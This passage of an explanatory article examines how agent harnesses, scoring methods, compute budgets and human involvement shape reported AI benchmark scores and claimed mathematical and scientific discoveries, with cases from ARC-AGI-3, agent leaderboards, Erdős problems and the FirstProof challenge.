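The scoring was also faulty, because it checked the format of the submission and its log but not whether the records were correct. A set of invented records earned 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set. The researchers therefore ran seven models at both L0 and L2 and scored every submission twice, once with the original scorer and once against the true records. The second score was *F*<sub>1</sub>, which combines the share of submitted records that are correct with the share of correct records that the model submitted.

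| | L0, original scorer | L0, true records | L2, original scorer | L2, true records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.523 | 0.000 |

At L0, all seven models submitted identical files, so better scoring could not have distinguished them. At L2, the original scorer gave Llama more than half marks for entirely wrong submissions. The models' real differences appeared only when the researchers changed both the harness and the scoring.

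If the harness makes every decision that affects the score, replacing the model doesn't change those decisions. A tie between two models could then mean that they are equally good, or that one is far better but the difference couldn't affect the score. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues propose crediting a score to the model only if the model makes the decisions that the benchmark claims to measure. Otherwise, the score belongs to the whole system, and that may be the score that someone buying the system wants.

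Leaving everything to the model can create a different problem, because its score may then depend on work that has little to do with handling errors. At L2, the model has to copy out the whole cleaned set of records. Llama had collected about 83% of the records at L1 but submitted none at L2, so its score of zero partly reflects trouble with the copying. L1 required no copying, but it didn't help compare the models, because their only decision was whether to skip, and they never did in 120 runs.

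The full three-level comparison covers only one benchmark, and the table comes from one of its tasks, with five runs per score. It shows that the problem can be total, but finding out how common the problem is elsewhere would require similar tests on other benchmarks.

### Can a leaderboard rank models?

Leaderboards for agents usually combine results from different harnesses and lack results for many model-harness pairs. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) examined how reliable the resulting model rankings are. Their main data came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers nine benchmarks, 13 harnesses and 54 models, counting different reasoning settings as different models.

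They used *generalizability theory*, a method from educational testing that separates lasting differences from those that depend on the conditions of the test:

reliability = variance of lasting differences / (variance of lasting differences + variance of irrelevant differences)

A reliability of 1 means that the test conditions had no effect on the order, and 0 means that the order reflects no lasting difference. Which effects are irrelevant depends on the claim. If a model does unusually well in one harness, that is a real advantage for someone choosing a product that contains both the model and the harness, but it is noise for someone ranking the models themselves.

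On the same data, the reliability of ranking complete model-harness systems was between 0.935 and 0.994 on every benchmark, compared with between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the models alone. A leaderboard can therefore be very useful for choosing which system to buy even when it is a poor guide to which model is better.

Adding more tasks doesn't solve this. If *M* is the variance of the lasting differences between models, *I* is the variance of the interaction between model and harness, and *n* is the number of harnesses, then reliability with unlimited tasks is

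*M* / (*M* + *I*/*n*)

If *M* is 4 and *I* is 8, reliability with two harnesses cannot exceed 4/(4 + 8/2), or 0.5, however many tasks there are. Using eight harnesses raises the limit to 4/(4 + 8/8), or 0.8. In the actual data, adding unlimited similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10 on any benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

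The harness also changed which tasks a model solved, sometimes without changing how many it solved. Two harnesses with equal scores may therefore suit different kinds of work.

The low figures are uncertain because six of the nine benchmarks had results from only two harnesses, and the other three had results from three. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two harnesses would agree on the order of the models, again on a scale from 0 to 1. For Online-Mind2Web the estimate was 0.151, with a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.577. There may be too few results to show how unreliable the ranking is.

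Claims about models alone are easier to defend when the evidence comes from varied tests. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of ranking models from about 0.44 to 0.75. Their adjusted estimates for each model also matched model rankings on four outside benchmarks better than plain averages did, although three of those comparisons included only six or seven models.

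### Capability at different budgets

All these scores also depend on how much time, computing and money the harness could use. A model's success rate usually rises with this budget, so a single score is only one point on a curve, and the curves of two models can cross. Suppose model A succeeds on 50% of tasks within ten minutes and 55% within an hour, while model B goes from 30% to 70%. Model A would score higher than model B on a test with a ten-minute limit but lower on one with a one-hour limit.

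Wang and colleagues recalculated their results as if they had stopped the runs earlier. With a 15-minute limit, the share of calculation runs that produced an answer would have differed by 0.49 between the best and worst harness, averaged over the models, compared with 0.29 for the full hour. A good part of the gap at 15 minutes therefore came from some harnesses being slower to answer. The difference in scores stayed between 0.04 and 0.05, since most answers to these difficult tasks earned little credit.

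Allowing more attempts also increases the share of repairs solved. MiniMax in OpenCode solved 63% of the software repairs per attempt, but 82% at least once in four attempts. If every repair had been equally difficult, four independent attempts would have solved about 98%. The actual figure is lower because the repairs vary in difficulty, and the model failed on eight of the 45 every time. To benefit from the extra attempts, a user needs a way to recognise a successful one.

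Spending more doesn't guarantee a better result. In Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol cost 2.97 times as much to run in Nanobot as in OpenClaw but completed fewer tasks in full. In one of the model-harness pairs that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in Pi CLI, the most expensive 5% of the software-repair runs used about 83% of the tokens, and failed attempts accounted for nearly all of the total. Comparing harnesses at equal time, tokens or cost can therefore produce three different rankings.

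The effort spent on elicitation is also part of a test's budget. Starace cites a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a software benchmark rose from 33% with little elicitation to 62.2% with much more. He also notes that when METR measured the length of tasks AI can complete, it spent two to three weeks of engineers' time adapting harnesses to two of the models and less on the others. METR treats its results as reasonable lower bounds. It is safer to read a score this way whenever it is still rising at the largest budget tested, because a user with a larger budget may get more from the same model.

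## Published benchmark scores that carry only the model's name

Most people see a benchmark score as a single number beside a model's name in a launch post, leaderboard or news story. The harness and its settings are often in a footnote or missing. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, shows how much a single number can leave out, because its makers later published one model's scores in two harnesses side by side.

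ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to learn what each action does and how to win. The score combines how many levels the player completes with how few actions they need, compared with people playing for the first time. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that built the benchmark, initially tested every model with the same system prompt and no custom harness. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build software for a particular task. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

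### Two settings that tripled a score

Even a minimal harness determines what information the model retains. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to how the harness handled memory. Sol writes private reasoning before each action, but the harness discarded it after every move, so Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

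OpenAI ran Sol again with its reasoning retained and with *compaction*, which summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI made both changes at once, so the scores don't show how much each contributed.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. The two sides also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of connection that lacked newer features. If it had, it treated the models equally, but the missing features may have put some at a greater disadvantage than others.

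### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

When OpenAI launched its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses, described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes that it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's maker designed. For Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

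ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts. All the scores come from the semi-private set, games that ARC Prize does not publish but has to send to the companies' servers during testing.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
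| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

The Provider Adapter adds 35.9 points over the Standard harness at maximum effort and 80.5 at low effort. The gap between the best and worst effort settings is 45.2 points in the Standard harness but only 3.2 in the Provider Adapter. The measured effect of reasoning effort on Astra's score therefore depends on the harness.

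For low and maximum effort, the interaction term is 98.6 − 98.0 − 62.7 + 17.5 = −44.6. It is probably negative because memory and effort can partly replace each other. A model that remembers its conclusions gains less from thinking hard on each move than one that has to work out the game again every time. In July, OpenAI saw Sol spend less time thinking before each action once it kept its reasoning, which is consistent with this explanation.

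Scores cannot exceed 100%, which also contributes to the interaction. Astra already scored 98.0% at low effort in the Provider Adapter, so more effort could add at most two points. On harder games, effort might still matter there.

Chance may also have affected the table, since ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run rather than average several. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.7 points higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort, which is hard to explain. If the low-effort run was unlucky, the 80.5-point difference is overstated. The widely quoted 99.9% is the highest of six similar scores, and the score at maximum effort was 98.6%.

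### Whether memory belongs to the model

ARC Prize wants a common interface because a company could otherwise raise its model's score by writing better memory software. It also believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games while deciding for itself what to write down. On this view, keeping useful notes is part of the ability the benchmark tests.

OpenAI argues that its models are trained with access to their earlier reasoning and keep that access in ChatGPT and Codex. A harness that deletes this reasoning therefore tests the model in a condition that users of those products don't encounter.

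Under the normal-conditions test, whether a score should include the memory features depends on who will use the model. ChatGPT and Codex always have these features, so it makes sense to include them for people using those products. A firm whose software switches between several companies' models through one basic interface may not have them, so the Standard score is probably a better guide for that firm. OpenAI urges developers to move from its older interface to the one that retains reasoning, which suggests that some still use the older one.

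What the software adds also matters. Retained reasoning is the model's own text, so keeping it gives the model no outside knowledge of the game, but a harness hand-crafted for one game may contain its builders' understanding of that game. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, made a similar distinction, according to the software company Noqta. He would prohibit harnesses made specifically to solve the benchmark but allow general settings open to all API users, if testers report the settings and the cost.

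Compaction is harder to classify, because a summary has to leave something out. In the Standard harness the model chooses what to keep, while in the Provider Adapter OpenAI's compaction feature does. This difference is a reason to exclude compaction from a test of whether a model can manage its own notes, but not from a test of whether it can work out the rules of a game.

ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses and labels each one, but it still leaves tools such as code execution off by default. When it separately ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model write and run code, Astra built its own maze solvers and planning programs. ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human testers had no such tools.

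Other developers have shown that models besides Astra are affected. ARC Prize measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026). NVIDIA then reported that the same model scored 100% on the public games when run in AVO, a harness with long-term memory and a supervisor that redirects the agent when it gets stuck. NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to AVO, because the reasoning setting and the test set-up also differed.

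Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar comparison less cautiously, presenting the difference between its score and 30.16% as intelligence that goes unused without a harness. Both results are self-reported. They are good evidence that Opus 5 could score above 30% with suitable software, but success on public games is weaker evidence than success on hidden ones, because developers can study the public games while they build.

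### 99.9% against 7.8%

News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as though changing the model alone had raised the score by 92.1 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that Astra was tested with the Provider Adapter and Sol with the Standard harness, and that the site's own launch coverage had made the same comparison too. With both models in the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, a gain of 54.9 points, which is about 40% smaller than the 92.1-point gain.

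The Next Web's headline goes too far the other way. Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction in OpenAI's July test, and it reached only 38.3%. The table combines that test with ARC Prize's results at maximum effort:

| | Minimal harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, semi-private games | 7.8% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 98.6% |

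Adding the memory features raised Sol's score by 25 points and Astra's by 35.9. Replacing Sol with Astra added 54.9 points in the minimal harness and about 60 with the memory features, so the better model made more difference than the better harness. The 60 is approximate because it compares scores on different games, and the two memory set-ups may not have been identical. ARC Prize describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones in its policy, but Sol scored higher on the public ones, so there is no obvious way to correct for the different games.

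The settings multiplied Sol's score by about three on the same public games. The Decoder made the increase look almost fivefold by comparing Sol's 38.3% with the official 7.8%, which came from a different set of games. Even Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, which explains harnesses to business readers, lists 99.9% as Astra's score without naming the harness that produced it.

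A company can also publish a score under a model's name and later replace it with one from a different configuration. Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post and found five altered figures, according to The Next Web. One change doubled a score for Sol by using a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

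### Two configurations under one name

The same problem affects tests that don't involve games. *Stop Reporting System-Level AI Reasoning as Individual Model Capability*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, takes its main example from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. GPT-5.5 scored 41.4%, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 57.2%. According to the paper, leaderboards list both scores under "GPT-5.5", although the Pro version also had tools and *parallel test-time compute*, which lets a system work on several lines of reasoning at once.

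OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card confirms that the ordinary and Pro versions share the same underlying model, so the 15.8-point gap can't be due to better training. But the Pro version had both tools and parallel computing, and the gap doesn't show how much each contributed. Separating their effects would require scores for the ordinary version with tools and the Pro version without them.

Some leaderboards separate the configurations. LLM Reference's *HLE Pro Compute* gives the 57.2% score its own page and warns that it is not the ordinary result with tools. However, it lists the harness as "not recorded", so readers can't tell what software produced the score.

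The position paper argues that leaderboards credit a single model for what an assembly of models, computing, tools and checking programs achieved. It draws on the theory of distributed cognition, which Hutchins applied to the cockpit, and sorts ways of running a model into four levels of complexity. Its pilot audit of 26 entries on 11 benchmarks found that undisclosed assemblies of this kind were pervasive. With only two or three entries per benchmark on average, the audit can show that the problem exists on prominent tests but can't estimate how common it is overall.

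In a much larger collection of reported results, EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards* finds that 78% leave out at least one relevant detail of the set-up, most often the limit on output length or the settings for choosing tokens. Without the length limit, others can't repeat the test exactly, though the omission isn't evidence that anyone used hidden tools.

### What to publish with a score

The position paper proposes a minimum standard called SCRP, which reports performance together with the computing power used. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes a protocol with the same initials, the Standardized Compute-Reporting Protocol. It may not be the same proposal, but it shows what such a report could contain. Evaluators list the computing used to generate answers, to score candidate answers and to verify them, along with the time taken. They can estimate the total computing for one question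 as:

total ≈ 2*P*<sub>policy</sub>*T*<sub>policy</sub> + 2*P*<sub>eval</sub>*T*<sub>eval</sub> + *C*<sub>verify</sub>

Here *P* is the number of parameters in a model and *T* is the number of tokens it processes. "Policy" refers to the model that writes the answers, "eval" to the one that scores them, and *C*<sub>verify</sub> is the computation used for any further checking. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes ten answers of 10,000 tokens each, and a model with 10 billion parameters reads them all to pick the best. Writing takes about 20 quadrillion operations and scoring takes 2 quadrillion. Producing the selected answer this way takes 11 times as much computation as writing a single answer, but readers could not tell that from a score published under the model's name alone.

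METR (2026) discusses three ways to present a score with its cost: the score at a fixed level of spending, the score at the point where more spending brings little improvement, or the spending needed to reach a fixed score. The second can mislead. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a score may stop rising only because the harness limits the number of turns or the time.

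In the Standard harness, Astra's run at extra-high effort cost about the same as its run at low effort but scored 41.8 points more. Readers would need to know the effort setting as well as the cost to make sense of these two results.

Zhang and colleagues, in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, propose a *Harness Card* that covers the software in seven parts:

| Part | What the card describes |
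|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, how the software isolates it, and limits on steps and tasks |
| Tools | Which tools the model has, how it calls them and how they report errors |
| Context | Input limit, summaries, searches of the history, and lasting memory |
| Scheduling | The agent's loop and the rules for retrying or passing on a problem |
| Observability | What the harness records about the run |
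| Verification | Checks on outputs, including the model's checks on itself |
| Governance | Permissions, limits on side effects, and points where a person must approve |

The context row would have shown the difference between Astra's two configurations. The last row is the most useful for distinguishing component-level claims from interaction-level ones, because it records whether a person had to approve anything during the run.

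Zhang and colleagues cite a SWE-bench Pro leaderboard, run by the company Morph, on which six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the same standard harness. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code, so readers of a close ranking need to know which harness each model used.

Publishers can already give some of this information in little space. Scale Labs includes the harness in the entries on some of its leaderboards, as in "Opus 5 (Claude Code) xHigh", but gives only the model's name on others. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark for computer science research, lists each agent's harness, its version, the reasoning effort and the output limit in a table. It leaves a cell empty if its researchers couldn't confirm the value, so readers can see which values are unconfirmed.

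### Cost, secrecy and joint training

Testing every configuration is expensive. Astra's twelve runs cost about $358,500 at retail prices, and each exceeded the $10,000 limit per run in ARC Prize's published policy. One run in each harness at maximum effort would have cost about $43,400, still too much for many academic groups. The expense is a strong objection to requiring several harnesses for every score, but a weak one to disclosing the settings used, because anyone who runs a test already has most of them and can write them down with little work.

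Companies may also want to keep their harnesses secret. Zhang and colleagues note that suppliers have strong competitive reasons to differentiate their software. Secrecy also makes the formula for computing power harder to apply, because outsiders often don't know how many parameters a commercial model has. Still, a company can disclose that a feature was on without explaining how it works. ARC Prize can't see Astra's hidden reasoning, but it can report that the harness preserved it. The Next Web notes that the Provider Adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, so others can repeat this kind of test without learning OpenAI's secrets.

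Disclosure doesn't prevent a company from trying many harnesses and publishing the best result. Zhang and colleagues leave this problem open. A company could at least state how many configurations it tried, as ARC Prize effectively does by printing all twelve scores.

The hardest objection concerns models that learn to work with a particular harness. Separating the model from the harness may seem artificial if the company trains the model with it and sells them together. Zhang and colleagues agree that this describes real products, but reply that anyone who wants to rank models still has to isolate the model's contribution. Their reply assumes that this is possible, though a harness shared by all the models may remove something that one model depends on and another barely uses.

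When the software allows it, evaluators can check whether a ranking holds by running each company's model in both companies' harnesses. This test may be impossible with Astra, because its hidden reasoning is available only through OpenAI's own service and a rival's harness may be unable to use it. The remaining option is to publish the score from the common harness beside the score from the company's own harness, and label both.

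## Case reports from mathematics and science

An evaluator who doubts a benchmark score can run the model again in another harness, but a discovery happens only once. When a mathematician proves a theorem with a model's help, the discovery provides only the joint score out of the four in the exam example. Usually nobody finds out whether she would have proved the theorem without the model, or the model without her. It soon becomes too late to try, because she now knows the proof, and later models may learn it in training once she publishes it.

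Reports of discoveries also tend to leave out failures. If a hundred researchers each give a model an open problem and one gets a proof, the public hears only about the proof.

People can contribute by choosing a problem that looks within reach and framing it precisely enough to have an answer. They may also give hints, select the most promising output and correct its mistakes. Afterwards, someone has to verify the result and recognise that it is new. The headline "AI solves open problem" could describe a case where people did all of this or almost none of it.

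### Open problems with published answers

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who wrote more than 1,500 papers, left behind hundreds of unanswered questions. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, originally for his own use, according to Quanta Magazine. The questions on the site have since become a popular test of AI.

In October 2025, GPT-5 got credit for solving Erdős problems when it had found solutions that other people had already published. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) recounts that GPT-5 identified ten such problems, all still marked "open" on Bloom's site.

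The confusion came partly from the word "open". In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that the label roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. At the end of that October, 685 of the site's 1,105 problems had this label. GPT-5 had found published solutions that earlier searches had missed, which is evidence that it can search the literature but not that it can prove new theorems.

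The search was still useful, because it also found partial progress on ten other problems and a misprint in the statement of another. The mistake is also hard to avoid. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems for testing AI, had to remove one problem when a later review found its answer in the literature.

### From 700 problems to 13 answers

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its mathematics agent, Aletheia, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then marked open. Aletheia is a harness around the company's Gemini Deep Think model. It writes a solution in ordinary mathematical language, checks it and revises it, and it can search the internet. Feng and colleagues report how many answers survived each stage:

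| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checks passed as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 |
| Apparently new answers | 5 |

Fifty of the technically correct answers solved a version of the problem that Erdős had not meant, often a trivially easy one. In some cases, the website or Erdős himself had left a condition out of the problem statement. More often, Aletheia had misinterpreted a technical term because nobody had given it the definitions on Bloom's site. Framing the problem is human work that is easy to overlook when it is done well, and leaving it out made Aletheia look less capable than it might have with a better prompt.

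Eight of the 13 answers were not new. Aletheia had found five in the literature and worked out the other three itself before people discovered earlier solutions. The number of apparently new answers had been as high as nine before the final literature search reduced it to five. A second paper by Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, reduces it to four by moving problem 935 to the list of rediscoveries. The reclassified answers were still correct.

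Feng and colleagues found it harder to establish whether a solution was new than whether it was right. Formal verification, in which a computer checks every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean, does not show whether a solution is new. A proof can pass the check even if it was found fifty years ago or answers a different question from the one posed.

The researchers also searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to make sure that it had not copied the solutions it seemed to have rediscovered. However, the underlying model might have absorbed those solutions during training and reproduced them without attribution, a risk the researchers call "subconscious plagiarism". One of these problems, number 397, was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 contest to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. This risk limits the information test described earlier,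 because a transcript can show what a person told the model during the conversation but not what the model already knew from other people's work.

Neither success rate measures Aletheia's ability well. The 1.9% rate (13 of 700) counts 488 problems that nobody graded, for which Aletheia offered no answer that passed its own checks, and some problems with faulty statements. The 6.5% rate (13 of 200) leaves out those 488. Even so, publishing all the counts is much more informative than announcing five solutions.

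The experts thought that none of the five new solutions deserved its own research paper, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. They concluded that the problems had remained open because few people had worked on them, not because they were hard. Later results were more substantial. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's famous conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

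### The same model without Aletheia

To find out how much the agent Aletheia contributed, Feng and colleagues gave the 13 problems to Gemini Deep Think, using the same underlying model without the agent. It solved eight of them, using about twice as much computing per problem as Aletheia.

| How Aletheia had answered | Problems | Also solved by Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| By finding a published solution | 5 | 1 |
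| By working out a solution | 8 | 7 |

On these problems, Aletheia's advantage seems to have come mostly from searching the literature rather than from constructing better proofs. The pattern differed on the prompts behind DeepMind's research papers, where Deep Think failed on all three questions for one paper and on the more important of two questions for another.

The researchers chose the 13 problems because Aletheia had solved them, so the comparison favours Aletheia and excludes any problem that Deep Think could solve but Aletheia could not. A fair comparison would run both systems on all 700 problems.

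One case comes closer to filling in the whole table of scores. A team of computer scientists needed a result from number theory to show that certain decision-making algorithms are fast. They asked number theorists for help, and Carlo Pagano proved one that was good enough. Several of his colleagues found variants with the same bound. Pagano also added the question to an internal DeepMind benchmark. An earlier version of Deep Think produced a valid proof, and Aletheia produced a different one with a better bound than any person or other model had found.

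People and models worked on the same question separately, so there is good evidence that Aletheia improved on the people's results. The comparison is weaker evidence of how Aletheia would do on the next question, because AI alone made no progress on most of the problems in the wider benchmarking effort.

### Levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose rating a result on two scales. One covers who produced the mathematics:

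| Level | Definition | Example from their own work |
|---|---|---|
| H, primarily human | People produced the core mathematics, and the AI's part was minor | The paper on decision-making algorithms |
| C, collaboration | Both contributed something essential | A paper on systems of interacting particles, for which Aletheia outlined the proof and people completed it |
| A, essentially autonomous | AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention | A paper calculating "eigenweights", a set of constants in arithmetic geometry |

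The other scale rates significance from 0, for a result suited to a contest or a student exercise, to 4, for a landmark breakthrough. The eigenweights paper gets A2, meaning its mathematics was autonomous and publishable. Most of the new Erdős solutions get A0. Rating autonomy and significance separately prevents a reader from taking "fully autonomous" to mean "important".

Level A describes the steps between the question and the answer, which still leaves a lot for people to do. In the eigenweights case, they posed the question and wrote the paper. In the Erdős case, they rewrote the solutions and corrected minor inaccuracies. The eigenweights result was also one of the few successes in the benchmarking effort, so someone had to recognise that it was worth publishing.

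Level H rests on a judgement that is hard to test. Feng and colleagues say that the researchers on the algorithms paper could have supplied the AI's part themselves, although Aletheia's bound was better than the ones people had found. They would also give an H to a paper whose main idea came to a mathematician while talking to an AI that made no mathematical contribution of its own, even if the research might never have happened without the AI. The scale measures who produced the mathematics. Someone who asked what changed when the mathematician got access to the AI could give the AI much more credit.

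Other scales define autonomy differently. At the highest level in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a researcher brings an idea and a plan, then inspects the agent's reports and changes its priorities as it works. The highest of six levels in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) requires a system to find important problems and produce knowledge without human intervention in the discovery process. A claim to "the highest level of autonomy" therefore means little unless the author names the scale.

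### Interaction cards

Feng and colleagues attach a *Human-AI Interaction Card* to some of their papers so that readers can check the evidence behind a rating. The card lists, in order, what the people asked and what each AI system returned, and links to the raw prompts and outputs.

The eigenweights card shows three requests, one for each of three families of mathematical groups, and a correct solution to each. Readers can check in the raw files that the prompts contain no steps of the proof. The card for the particles paper shows a much larger human contribution. Aletheia returned an outline with the crucial ideas, and the mathematicians worked out the details and devised simpler proofs.

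A card can accurately record an answer without showing that it was chosen from several. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* reports in a footnote that the mathematicians also gave the particles question to other models and found only Aletheia's answer useful. The card lists only that answer, so a reader who relied on it would not know about the other attempts.

### Ten questions with secret answers

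First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, removed some of these uncertainties. A group of mathematicians released ten questions from their own research and kept the answers private for eight days, so AI systems could not look them up. Every team had the same questions. The organisers required AI systems to work without any mathematical ideas from humans.

In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia with two versions of Gemini. They pasted in the questions unchanged and did not respond to anything the agents wrote. Experts then judged the answers and picked the better one for each question.

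| | Judged correct | Judged inadequate or wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, first version | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Aletheia, second version | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Better answer to each question | 6 | 0 | 4 |

The bottom row includes one proof that only five of seven experts accepted. DeepMind reported a score of six, so choosing between answers added one or two questions to the score. Feng and colleagues admit that this choice drew on their expertise and regard human selection as a potentially huge advantage unrelated to the AI's ability. The AI wrote each proof without help, but its score depended partly on experts choosing between its answers.

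Human selection can also replace some computing. For the tenth question, two researchers repeatedly sampled the public version of Deep Think and combined its best outputs. They reached the best possible bound, as Aletheia had, but with much less computing.

OpenAI gave its model more help. It says its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. The model may have come up with these strategies itself, but it learned from the suggestions which ones a person thought promising. OpenAI says the staff also asked the model to expand parts of a proof after hearing from experts, passed material between the model and ChatGPT, and chose the best of a few attempts for some questions.

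*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that about five of OpenAI's solutions held up under expert review. The difference between five and six is very weak evidence of which model is better, because the two teams gave different kinds of help. OpenAI's model was also still in training during the challenge, so its attempts came from several versions.

### Counting the successes

After the confusion over GPT-5, the mathematician Terence Tao set up a community wiki to track AI's contributions to the Erdős problems. It separates results that AI produced alone from collaborations with people. Feng and colleagues warn that public forums mostly report successes, so a list of solved problems gives an incomplete picture of what AI can do.

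Lists of problems credited to models also get shorter when people check them. In early 2026, Feng and colleagues counted eleven Erdős problems that language models had solved at least partly by themselves, including their own five. One of the eleven already had a different published solution, and another was problem 935, which they later reclassified. Four more followed earlier human arguments closely, according to Kevin Barreto, who was partly responsible for those results. That leaves five, one of which follows immediately from published theorems.

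Companies often announce results without giving the number of attempts. In August 2026, OpenAI released Astra's solutions to ten open problems, with a Lean proof for each. It had not yet launched the model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems Astra had failed to solve.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OpenAI's release that October contained 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, from about 4,000 attempted problems. If each family answers one problem, the success rate is about 9%. The true rate could be lower, because about half of the output was unverified at release.

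OpenAI listed itself as the author of the manuscripts and named no people. This authorship choice is weak evidence of how much of the work people did. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, examined two of the manuscripts and found that the collection describes them as the output of an internal model, with no substantial rewriting by people. But Tian and Narayanan could not tell whether the model had answered a single prompt or worked through many rounds in a harness. One of the two main results had a Lean proof. For the other, they found no record that a person or a computer had checked the whole argument.

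DeepMind's researchers, by contrast, think people should always write mathematics papers, even when AI produces all of the mathematics, because only people can be accountable for errors and missing attributions.

Software can also choose which problems to work on. AutoMath, a public program described in *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026), searches for open problems, selects which to attempt and keeps a registry of its attempts, though people posed the problems it chooses from. The registry would let readers count failures as well as successes if the developers publish all of it.

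### A disputed enzyme and two rejected results

In September 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Both accounts can be true, since Claude may have helped with a discovery to which the Copenhagen group had also contributed. How to divide the credit depends on whether the group's findings reached the work that Anthropic announced. If they were in the material Claude worked from, the group supplied part of the solution. If the group shared them in an unrelated conversation, they may have had no influence, unless they later entered the model's training data.

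Dated transcripts from both sides and a record of what data went into the model would help settle this. Researchers could also give the original task to the same version of Claude without the group's findings. If it reached the same result repeatedly, the findings were probably unnecessary. Failure would be harder to interpret, since the first success might have been lucky.

Computer science offers a case where the answers were less likely to have leaked. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly.

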